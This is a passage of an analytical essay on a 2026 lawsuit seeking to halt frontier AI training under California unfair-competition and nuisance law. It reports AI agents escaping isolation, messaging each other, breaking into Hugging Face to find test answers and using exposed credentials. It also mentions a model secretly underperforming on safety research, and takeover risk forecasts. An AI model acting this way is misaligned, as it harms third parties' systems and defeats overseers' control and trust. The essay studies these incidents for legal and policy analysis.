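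The followers may also slow down once the leaders stop. Followers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Willison (2026) reported that Amodei had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, distillation and access to American chips help determine whether Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, since it loses customers to cheaper copies. If the account is right, followers could keep distilling Fable 5.2, which would stay on sale, but would have no better model to distill. They would also no longer learn from the leaders' new releases what is possible. They might therefore reach the limit roughly on schedule and then slow down, though nobody has measured by how much.

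Chinese developers would also have to build models beyond the current frontier with far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

American outsiders face no such shortage. Amazon closed its AGI lab in July and released Ergo on 1 December. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand thought Ergo had come "out of nowhere". Microsoft owns some of the world's largest data centres and, under terms announced in October 2025, has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Both companies could hire researchers who no longer had frontier models to train, and might even rent chips that the defendants no longer needed. The order would increase the reward for racing, because either company could then take the lead.

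The nonprofits could reply that they can sue Microsoft and Amazon next. The same state law applies to both companies' business in California, and a first victory would be a strong warning to them. But a Chinese company that publishes its model online is much harder to reach, and a court cannot recall the file once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who spoke on the same panel as Hendrycks, said that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That objection is weaker against the nonprofits' order than against a worldwide ban, because monitors would have to watch only five companies. Limiting the order to those companies would also leave many other developers unrestricted.

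### Harms from the models people already use

Existing models would stay in use, so any harm they do would continue. Children, whose online safety is Heat Initiative's concern, would still have the same chatbots.

Current models can already do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, on its own, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. An injunction against five American companies would not affect that model.

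The nonprofits can defend the order without claiming that it would undo present harm. Their better argument is that each new generation of models adds to the danger, and that a company with no new model to launch has more staff to repair the old one. Companies might plausibly assign those staff to repairs, but the order wouldn't require it, and they could just as easily move their engineers to advertising or sales.

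### Whether safety research needs stronger models

One objection to a pause is that safety researchers must build much more capable models to find out whether a method that controls today's models will control those too. Amodei thinks this objection was right in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria".

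Amodei no longer thinks so. In the September essay he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for research, and predicts that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The prediction is untested, but there is support for his claim about current models. OpenAI discovered that GPT-6 Astra secretly did worse work on safety research, and its researchers could study that problem for months without a stronger model. They could also train small models with deliberate flaws, which would fall below the limit, and test whether their methods find the flaws.

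Stronger models could also help by doing safety research. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that any single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a hope that AI systems will solve the problem while they are rapidly improving. A permanent capability limit would rule that out. Today's models may not be good enough to do the research, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in their November tests useful.

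Yet Christiano favours a pause now. He argues that the companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a very powerful system, and the company that built it could no longer slow down even if it saw the system going wrong. This security work doesn't need a stronger model. A pause would probably do little harm to safety research in general in the first year or two, but more once researchers have learned most of what they can from the November models.

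### Chips and methods in the meantime

A pause in training would not stop anyone from building data centres, so the companies might immediately train a much larger model when the court lifted the order. Society would then have to adjust to one big jump instead of several smaller ones.

Existing trends give a rough upper limit on the size of that jump. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for two years and the older chips stayed in use, total capacity would reach about six times its present size (2.5²). A company with the same share of it could do a 60-day training run in about ten days. If algorithms also kept improving at their pace up to 2023, they would add another factor of eight, increasing the company's effective computing capacity about 50-fold in total.

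The real figure would probably be much lower. The companies would order fewer chips if they could not train better models, and they would use many of the spare ones to serve customers. Some improvements in method also come only from large training runs. But no leading developer is publicly known to have stopped frontier training for a year or more and then resumed, so nobody has evidence for the size of the effect.

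Under a narrow reading of "developing" in the order, researchers could spend the whole pause improving their methods on small models, the work Christiano most wants to stop. The court could reduce the jump by lifting the limit in stages, for example by allowing a fixed rise in the capability index every six months and requiring tests at each stage. The companies would then have little to gain from stockpiling chips.

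### Defenders, doctors and scientists

Stopping only five companies looks riskiest in cybersecurity. Companies that defend computer networks would keep the models of November 2026, while attackers could use open-weight models that reached the same level around May or June 2027. If foreign developers then went further, attackers might have better tools than the defendants could lawfully sell. Amodei makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, where he calls AI systems likely to be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

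Defenders could download the open-weight models too, which removes part of the disadvantage. The slow part of defence is also sometimes delivering patches rather than finding flaws. In the Firefox test, developers had already written the patches, but users were at risk because they hadn't received them. Getting patches to people faster would help more than a cleverer model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes more people and money going into patching after a wave of serious flaws became public in October, and cites a newspaper report that emergency response teams were strained. A year without better models might give those teams time to catch up, if attackers' models also stopped improving.

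Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay would lead to an enormous number of deaths. But present use in biology is more modest. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists report using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they use the language models for reading, writing and programming. All of that could continue with the models of November 2026.

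An order that restricted models by general capability would probably also allow new versions of AlphaFold, because they do one kind of task and would score very low on a general index. Hendrycks would expressly exempt them. He also said that the leading companies other than Google put few people on healthcare, because their revenue comes from coding, and that some have at most one person working on it. If that is accurate, much of the medical benefit of frontier models depends on other organisations applying them, and those organisations still have a lot of work to do applying current models.

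### Revenue and investment

The order would cost the five companies very different amounts. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models. Anthropic had only recently become profitable, with two profitable quarters in a row by September, according to Karpf.

The companies' current revenue comes from existing models, so it would not disappear on the day of the order, but it would shrink as cheaper competitors caught up. In September, Mozilla found an open-weight model two index points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If Anthropic had to match that price across its whole business and sold the same amount, its revenue would fall by 70%. This illustration is pessimistic because many customers would stay for reliability, security or convenience, and lower prices usually increase use. Anthropic would also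 save much of what it now spends on training.

Anthropic's appeal to investors depended on future growth. Karpf notes that the company was citing a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It could hardly hope to win that market with its existing models, so a lasting capability limit would remove much of the prospect.

The companies have also committed large sums to data centres. Early in 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. This spending is only partly an investment in better models, since the same buildings run search, advertising and existing AI products. However, a company that borrowed to build a training cluster would still have to repay the debt while the cluster earned less than planned.

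### The forecasts behind the disagreement

People who agree about nearly all these effects can still disagree about a pause because they expect dangerous AI at different times. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have outlined a similar picture a decade ago, apart from the timing.

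Two other researchers gave differing forecasts in late November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and he expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software over the next three years at 10–20% and thinks it is too early to pause. They mainly disagree about whether AI systems could keep making themselves much better with a fixed supply of chips. The evidence so far comes from AI systems that speed up human researchers, and it doesn't settle what would happen without the humans.

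Researchers had similar disagreements in 2025. That October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. Their ban would cover every developer but would start at a much higher level of capability than the nonprofits' limit. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, argued instead that AI would change society over decades because organisations adopt technology slowly. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI, partly because restrictions concentrate power. But slow adoption weakens one argument against a pause, since organisations that have barely begun to use current models would lose little by waiting a year for better ones.

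Whether a delay would save lives on balance depends heavily on the forecasts, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion). Christiano's estimate of the risk is high enough to allow a much larger reduction, although a takeover need not kill everyone. For someone who puts the total danger at one in a thousand, even a year's pause that removed all of it would be expected to lose more lives than it saved. If developers outside the suit carried on, the order would delay fewer cures but also prevent less of the danger.

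## The unfair competition claim on which the order depends

A judge could order a pause only to stop or prevent a violation of California law, even if they thought it was wise. No California statute forbids companies from building better AI models, so the nonprofits rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Its core wording dates from 1933 and covers almost any business practice that breaks another law.

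### From a violation to an order

Section 17200 of the UCL defines unfair competition to include any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three, and the nonprofits rely on "unlawful" and "unfair", according to Hetzscholdt. The legislature added the word "act" in 1992 so that a single event could be enough, which means that OpenAI can't defeat the claim merely by calling the July break-in an isolated accident.

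Section 17203 lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The wording covers the models the companies run now, what their models did in July, and their plans for their next models. But California courts won't issue an injunction over past conduct unless it is likely to happen again. A plan counts only if the planned conduct would be unlawful or unfair, so the nonprofits can't win just by proving that the companies intend to build stronger models. Any order must also be necessary to prevent the illegal practice.

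The "unlawful" branch lets a plaintiff sue under the UCL over a violation of another law. In 1998 the California Supreme Court allowed a company called Stop Youth Addiction to sue the supermarket chain Lucky Stores under the UCL for selling cigarettes to children, even though the criminal statute against such sales gave private parties no right to sue. The nonprofits could similarly base their claim on a computer-crime statute, even though nobody broke into their computers. They would still have to prove every element of that crime, including what the defendant knew.

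The "unfair" branch doesn't require a violation of another law. Courts disagree about what it does require.

### The July break-in and the other alleged intrusions

The companies have confirmed much of the nonprofits' leading example. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had gained unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

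On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a way onto the internet and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that models in other tests had entered a few more.

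OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some of them copied private test material into a public dataset. The agents first ran code on the servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, so the nonprofits are right that the company noticed only days later. OpenAI says that "no human directed" the agents' actions.

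Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs open their complaint with four more examples. They allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. The plaintiffs cite news reports rather than company statements for these examples, so they remain allegations. The reports attribute the New Mexico and Australian incidents to OpenAI's models and the other two to Anthropic's.

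A company is liable under the UCL only for practices it took part in or controlled, so the nonprofits would need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

### Which laws the five practices might break

*Deploying systems that hack other people's computers* has the clearest legal basis. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without permission or to cause such access, and it also covers copying data. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly prohibits intentional access without authorisation. Hugging Face almost certainly gave no permission. But both laws require a guilty state of mind, and OpenAI's staff apparently neither wanted nor expected the attack.

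The nonprofits could answer that OpenAI had warning signs. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal server, and it resumed its cybersecurity tests once it had rebuilt the server. The managers handling the incident did not understand how significant the earlier activity was. This is good evidence of carelessness, but a criminal statute that uses the word "knowingly" usually requires more. Knowing that agents can reach the internet is also different from knowing that they will break into a particular company.

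One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Courts attribute employees' knowledge to their company, but no settled rule does the same for a model's reasoning. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't establish the missing intent, though, and companies keep their other defences. After July, it would be harder for any of the five to claim surprise if its agents did the same thing again.

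*Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control* overlaps with hacking but is broader. The intrusion laws may apply if an agent escapes into someone else's computer. But if it escapes only into another part of its developer's network, as OpenAI's agents also did in July, it has not entered anyone else's property. No California statute requires every AI system to be escape-proof.

*Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks* could violate California's SB 53 if a company misrepresented those risks or ignored its own published safety rules. Weapons laws are less promising because they generally punish people who knowingly help to make a weapon. A company that released a general-purpose model with safeguards against weapon-making would rarely be doing that.

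*Recursive self-improvement* and *developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence* violate no specific prohibition. Companies have long used their products to design better ones, and no statute sets a maximum level of machine intelligence. The nonprofits' case against these two practices therefore depends almost entirely on public nuisance and the "unfair" branch.

### Public nuisance

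Under section 3479 of California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The nonprofits seem to have written their claim with these sections in mind. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems. Maintaining a public nuisance is a misdemeanour, which makes it easier to use as the basis for a claim under the "unlawful" branch.

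*People v. ConAgra* (2017) shows how broadly nuisance law can apply. Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors in the first half of the twentieth century, when selling it was legal. The trial judge found three companies liable and ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the danger. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding for homes built before 1951, because the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it would harm children, but excluded later homes for lack of evidence. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

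Under *ConAgra*, a company can create a nuisance by selling a lawful product, and a court can order it to do much more than stop selling the product. The company's contribution need only be a substantial factor in the harm, not the main cause. These points help the nonprofits, but the plaintiffs in *ConAgra* were public authorities, and the paint was already on people's walls.

In a closer case, *Sierra Club v. Exxon Mobil*, private environmental groups sued Exxon for nuisance and, separately, under the UCL. They alleged that it had produced single-use plastic and promoted it as recyclable while knowing that it would pollute. In its *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the nuisance claim continue but dismissed the UCL claim, giving the groups 30 days to rewrite it. At that stage the judge had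 to assume that the groups' factual allegations were true. The decision does not bind a state court, but both sides in the AI case will probably cite it.

Exxon argued that the groups were disguising an ordinary complaint about a dangerous product as a nuisance claim. The judge disagreed because the groups accused Exxon of actively creating a hazard, not just of failing to warn about one. The AI companies would probably make the same argument, and a court could reject it again.

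The environmental groups based their UCL claim on wildlife statutes that forbid anyone to "permit" pollution to pass into state waters. The claim failed partly because the judge held that Exxon could not permit something it no longer controlled, and it had no control over a bottle after selling it. The AI nonprofits can distinguish their case because OpenAI was running the July agents on its own systems when they attacked Hugging Face. The distinction is weaker for models that people have downloaded, because their developers can't switch them off.

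The judge also refused to import nuisance concepts into the UCL claim, a passage the AI companies would surely quote. But the environmental groups wanted to use those concepts to broaden the meaning of "permit" in another statute, while the AI nonprofits appear to be borrowing the nuisance statutes themselves, which is a more ordinary use of the UCL.

Suing under the UCL may also let the nonprofits avoid section 3493 of the Civil Code, which lets a private party sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that party. The environmental groups could point to plastic on their own property. Staff time spent responding to AI is a less obvious special injury, because many other organisations have also had to respond. The companies would argue that plaintiffs should not be able to escape section 3493 by suing under a different statute. That argument is serious, because California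 courts do stop plaintiffs from using the UCL to get around an outright ban on a claim.

### When a future danger is a nuisance

Most of the harm that the nonprofits want to prevent has not happened. The companies could use that fact against them by citing *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange*, a 1994 California Court of Appeal decision. In that case, property owners beside an airport objected to jet fuel tanks that they feared might explode. The court held that fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance claim. The owners' public nuisance claim also failed, because they had no special injury.

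The AI nonprofits can reply that the fuel tanks had never exploded, whereas AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers. This is a good reply for the models involved and for similar ones running under similar conditions, because a court need not wait for another break-in before ordering a company to fix a hazard that has already caused one.

The reply is harder to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. Courts can prevent a nuisance before it begins, but they generally want convincing evidence that it will occur, not just that it might. For example, neighbours may be able to stop a planned factory if its only possible method of production would poison their wells. They would probably lose if the factory could operate safely with good filters and the dispute was about whether the owner would install them. The AI companies would compare better containment and monitoring to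 those filters. The nonprofits would answer that nobody has yet built safeguards that work, and would cite the companies' own warnings.

The size of the possible harm should matter too. A 1% chance of a bad smell is not a nuisance, but few people would accept a 1% chance that a chemical plant would kill everyone in the city. In California, an interference must be substantial and unreasonable to count as a nuisance, which leaves room to consider both probability and severity. But this test gives judges no rule for cases where experts' estimates of the probability differ a hundredfold.

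In 1996 the California Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over electric and magnetic fields from power lines, because a jury's finding that the fields were dangerous enough to be a nuisance would have contradicted the state's utilities regulator, which had reviewed the evidence and found no such danger. No California regulator has made a similar finding about frontier AI, so the companies would lack that defence.

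### The competing tests for unfairness

The leading decision on the "unfair" branch is the 1999 case *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*. Sellers of mobile phones had sued a network operator for selling phones below cost. The California Supreme Court thought the existing definitions of unfairness were too vague, and held that in a suit between competitors, conduct is unfair only if it threatens competition or violates the policy of antitrust law. It left open what test applies when the plaintiff isn't a competitor. Lower courts have since used at least three tests, and the California Supreme Court noted the disagreement in 2020 without resolving it.

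| Test | What the plaintiff must show | How it would apply to the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct | The judge would weigh the danger of stronger models against their benefits |
| Tethering | The conduct violates a public policy found in a specific law | The nonprofits would need a law whose policy is against building such models |
| Federal Trade Commission | A substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Victims of a break-in could not avoid it, but many of them are not the companies' customers |

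The balancing test is the nonprofits' best option because it would let them put their whole case about catastrophic risk before the judge. Hetzscholdt thinks the complaint tends to confuse not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. He points out that nobody can predict aircraft or medicines with certainty either, and that society allows them because people can assess and manage the risks. But the comparison also helps the nonprofits, because airlines and drug companies generally need a federal agency's approval before putting a new aircraft or medicine into use, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough.

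The tethering test would be much harder to satisfy. In the Exxon case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a general policy against a social ill was not specific enough. The judge worried that the theory would have no limit, because "virtually all human activity" harms the environment in some way. The AI nonprofits could point to the computer-intrusion laws, which express a specific policy against hacking. They would have more trouble finding one against recursive self-improvement. SB 53 is the obvious candidate because it names the dangers in the complaint, but it deals with them mainly by requiring disclosure.

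### SB 53 and the safe-harbour argument

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must disclose their safety standards and whether their models could pose catastrophic risks, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

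A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

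The Hugging Face break-in may not have counted as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But whether they deceived OpenAI by hiding messages in an internal server is open to dispute.

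The companies would argue that the legislature considered these dangers, chose disclosure over a ban, and so gave a safe harbour to developers who comply. Under *Cel-Tech*, a safe harbour exists only if another law actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct; a law's failure to prohibit the conduct is not enough. SB 53 contains no statement that a company may build any model it likes as long as it publishes a framework. Its closing provisions describe its duties as cumulative with those under other laws, and preserve existing rights and remedies. A full safe harbour is therefore very unlikely.

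Section 3482 of the Civil Code has a separate exception for nuisance, under which nothing done "under the express authority of a statute" can be a nuisance. Courts also read this exception strictly, and a duty to describe a model's risks is not express authority to create them.

SB 53 could still weaken the nonprofits' argument on unfairness. A judge who had to find California's policy on frontier AI in a specific statute would look first to SB 53, which allows development to continue under supervision. The companies could add that in 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A veto is weak evidence of what existing law means, but it would support the companies' broader argument that such choices belong to the legislature.

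The nonprofits could also use SB 53 in their favour. A company that broke its own safety framework would violate the statute, and the nonprofits might borrow that violation under the "unlawful" branch. The companies would object that private groups have no role in enforcing SB 53, since only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. The nonprofits would reply, as in the cigarette case, that they were seeking an injunction, not penalties. If they won on this ground, however, the court would most naturally order the company to follow its framework.

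### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public without having suffered any injury. California's voters changed that with Proposition 64. Section 17204 now requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition.

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its staff's time. The doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy that discouraged referrals to doctors outside its network. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members about it. The association paid for that time and could have used it for something else, so the court treated it as an economic loss. The court required that the policy threaten a mission the association already had, and it excluded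 time spent preparing the lawsuit.

The Exxon judge applied this rule to environmental groups that had diverted resources to deal with plastic pollution, and found that they had standing under the UCL. The AI nonprofits similarly claim to have diverted resources. EconoTimes mentions this claim only for Irreplaceable, but Dino reports that all the plaintiffs make it.

That is probably enough for the early stages, when a judge takes the allegations as true. Irreplaceable would later need records to prove them. The strongest evidence would be that it cancelled a project with a budget and a start date because its staff were helping people respond to a particular incident. Staff hours spent studying AI in general or collecting material for the complaint would help much less. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, since it presumably planned to work on AI risk anyway. The case could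 probably continue even if only one of the four plaintiffs had standing, because they all want the same order.

The words "as a result of" create a further difficulty. If Irreplaceable diverted staff because of the break-ins, it has standing to challenge the practices that led to them. The companies would argue that this doesn't give it standing to challenge recursive self-improvement, which may not have caused it any loss yet. Irreplaceable could reply that it also spent time preparing people for the dangers of future systems. But an organisation that chooses to prepare for a possible harm is in a weaker position than the doctors' association, which was responding to a policy already in force.

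Federal courts are stricter about standing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug could not create standing by spending money to campaign against it. State courts don't have to follow that decision, which gives the nonprofits a good reason to prefer a state court in San Francisco.

### Whether the violation would justify this order

Even if the nonprofits proved a violation and their own loss, the judge would still have to connect the violation to the order. That connection differs greatly among the five practices.

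| Alleged practice | Best legal basis | Order that would most directly prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying systems that hack | Computer-intrusion laws | Run hacking tests only on machines with no route to outside networks |
| Deploying systems that can escape control | Intrusion laws, if the system reaches outside computers | Let agents work unattended only after independent containment tests |
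| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | SB 53 and public nuisance | Hold back each model until its safeguards pass an outside review |
| Recursive self-improvement | Public nuisance or unfairness | The autonomous-research ban |
| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | Public nuisance or unfairness | A capability limit, perhaps well above today's models |

The nonprofits' two requests address the practices with the weakest legal basis. Their strongest claim, about hacking, would tend to support an order they have not requested. Hetzscholdt makes the related criticism that the evidence of serious risk is much stronger than the case for this injunction.

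The capability limit also would not have prevented the July break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model both existed well before 12 November, so neither could be more capable than the best systems OpenAI had on that date. Under the requested order, OpenAI could legally repeat the test with the same models and reduced safeguards. The autonomous-research ban might not prevent this either, because the agents were taking a test, not designing a better model.

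Courts have often dealt with a dangerous product by restricting how a company sells it. In 1992 a California appeal court upheld an order in a UCL case against Alta-Dena, a dairy that had advertised raw milk as especially healthy. The order made the dairy print health warnings on its cartons and in its advertisements, but allowed it to keep selling raw milk. The AI companies would similarly ask for rules on testing, monitoring and disclosure. They would also rely on OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI attributes the danger to capable models running without sufficient safeguards, and describes stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring as part of the solution.

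The nonprofits have a good reply. An order against intrusions would require the companies to do something that at least one of them had already tried and failed to do. OpenAI was trying to isolate its agents when they escaped. According to its timeline, agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day it finished rebuilding the compromised server. The court could punish a violation only after somebody's computers had been harmed, and a stronger model might cause much more damage before anyone noticed.

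They could also cite the San Jose gang injunction. Standing on a street corner with a friend is legal, but the California Supreme Court let a judge forbid it in one neighbourhood because it contributed to a nuisance. On that reasoning, a judge could forbid the lawful act of training a better model if it would lead to unlawful break-ins and nothing less would prevent them. OpenAI gave some support for the connection in its August account, where it accepted that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks may require "pacing capabilities when needed".

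This reply depends on the claim that no smaller restriction would work, and the July incident doesn't prove that. OpenAI's test machines could fetch software through a server that was connected to the internet. Removing that connection would make some tests slower and less realistic, but it is a much smaller restriction than ending the development of better models. Cutting off internet access would be less useful for customers' agents, since most of them need it to do their jobs.

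A conditional order would fit the evidence better. The court could forbid a company to train a more capable model until independent testers had confirmed that the company could contain and monitor its existing models. This would directly address the break-ins. The capability limit, as reported, contains no such condition.

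## Whether a judge would grant the order before trial

A preliminary injunction could matter more to the nonprofits than a victory at trial, since the companies may keep improving their models until the trial. California judges have wide discretion in applying the state's flexible test for granting one.

### Two factors on a sliding scale

The judge weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win at trial, and compares the harm they would suffer without an order with the harm the defendants would suffer under one. Chief Justice Rose Bird explained in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that the purpose is to minimise the harm a mistaken interim decision may cause.

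IT Corporation ran a hazardous waste site under a county permit. The county argued that the permit covered only geothermal and pesticide wastes, and its planning director testified that about 66% of what the site took in over two months came from other industries. After nine days of hearings over three months, the trial judge issued a preliminary injunction barring the other wastes. The California Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. The justices did not consider the company's substantial loss of revenue "grave or irreparable", because it could go on processing the permitted wastes. The nonprofits would surely quote that passage, since the five AI companies could likewise go on selling their existing models.

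Imperial County had an advantage the nonprofits lack. If a government body shows that it will probably prove a violation of an ordinance that expressly provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant then has to show that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. Private plaintiffs ordinarily have to present evidence of harm, a rule the California Court of Appeal (2015) repeated from an earlier Supreme Court decision. The Unfair Competition Law protects the public, so the nonprofits could probably rely on harm to other people as well as to themselves, but they would have to prove it.

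A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on the other. Justice Marvin Baxter applied this sliding scale in *Butt v. State of California*, a case about a school district near San Francisco that ran out of money in April 1991 and planned to close six weeks early. Parents sued on 17 April. On 29 April, two days before the planned closure, a judge ordered the state to make sure that the district's 31,500 students got a full school year or its equivalent. The state Supreme Court upheld that order in 1992, but held that the trial judge had gone too far in approving the use of money that the legislature had meant for other programmes. A California court can therefore act very quickly, and against a powerful defendant, when the harm is obvious and its date is known.

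Baxter also set two limits on the sliding scale. However great the harm, a judge may not grant a preliminary injunction unless the plaintiffs have some possibility of winning, and the relief they can get before trial is limited by what they would be likely to get after it. The second limit is a serious problem for the nonprofits because their strongest claim, about hacking, would most naturally lead to an order about testing and containment. If a judge would not impose the capability limit after a full trial on the break-ins, the sliding scale does not justify imposing it earlier.

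The evidence of harm has to be specific too. In *City of L. A. v. Cnty. of Kern*, supporters of a Kern County ballot measure said that spreading treated sewage on farmland was dangerous. The appeal judges found that the record so far did not support them, and that the plaintiffs, who wanted to keep spreading it, faced a substantial likelihood of harm. In 2021 another California judge had better evidence from the plaintiffs but still refused a preliminary injunction. *Superior court denies preliminary injunction in Cayla J. v. State of California*, from the California School Boards Association, reports that families wanted the state to make up for unequal schooling during the pandemic. The judge thought they had some likelihood of winning, but found the harm to students difficult to measure against the harm to the state. A judge in the AI case might well have the same difficulty comparing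 harms.

Either outcome would be hard to overturn. An appeal court reverses a decision on a preliminary injunction only for abuse of discretion, which Bird described as exceeding the bounds of reason or contradicting undisputed evidence. Two San Francisco judges could therefore reach opposite results on the same papers, and an appeal court might uphold both.

### What counts as the status quo

California courts often say that a preliminary injunction is meant to preserve the status quo until they decide the case, as the California Court of Appeal (1987) did. That purpose is much harder to apply to an industry whose normal state is continuous development than to a dispute between neighbours over cutting down a tree.

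The nonprofits would probably define the status quo as the level of capability the companies' models had reached on 12 November, which the order would maintain. The companies would define it as their practice of training better models, which began long before the suit. Both descriptions are accurate. The same ambiguity would arise if neighbours sued a company that builds a new hotel every year. An order halting work on the latest hotel would keep the land as it is, while an order against building any more hotels would change how the company has always operated. The capability limit is closer to the second order because it covers every future model above the baseline instead of one planned training run.

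In 1916 the California Supreme Court defined the status quo as "the last actual peaceable, uncontested status" before the dispute. For the break-ins, that could mean the months before July 2026. But for AI development in general, the dispute goes back at least to March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4. The companies' models were much weaker then but already improving quickly, so the definition doesn't settle whether a judge should preserve the models' level of capability or the companies' practice of improving them.

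A court can change the status quo before trial if it has a good enough reason. In the California Supreme Court's *Common Cause v. Board of Supervisors* (1989), the plaintiffs had won interim relief that neither preserved the status quo nor restored an earlier one. The justices reversed it because the plaintiffs had no likelihood of winning, and said that any error about the status quo would not have deprived the court of jurisdiction. Judges look more closely at mandatory orders than at prohibitory ones, according to a case note by the law firm Severson, so a ban on training new models would be easier to get than an order to withdraw existing ones.

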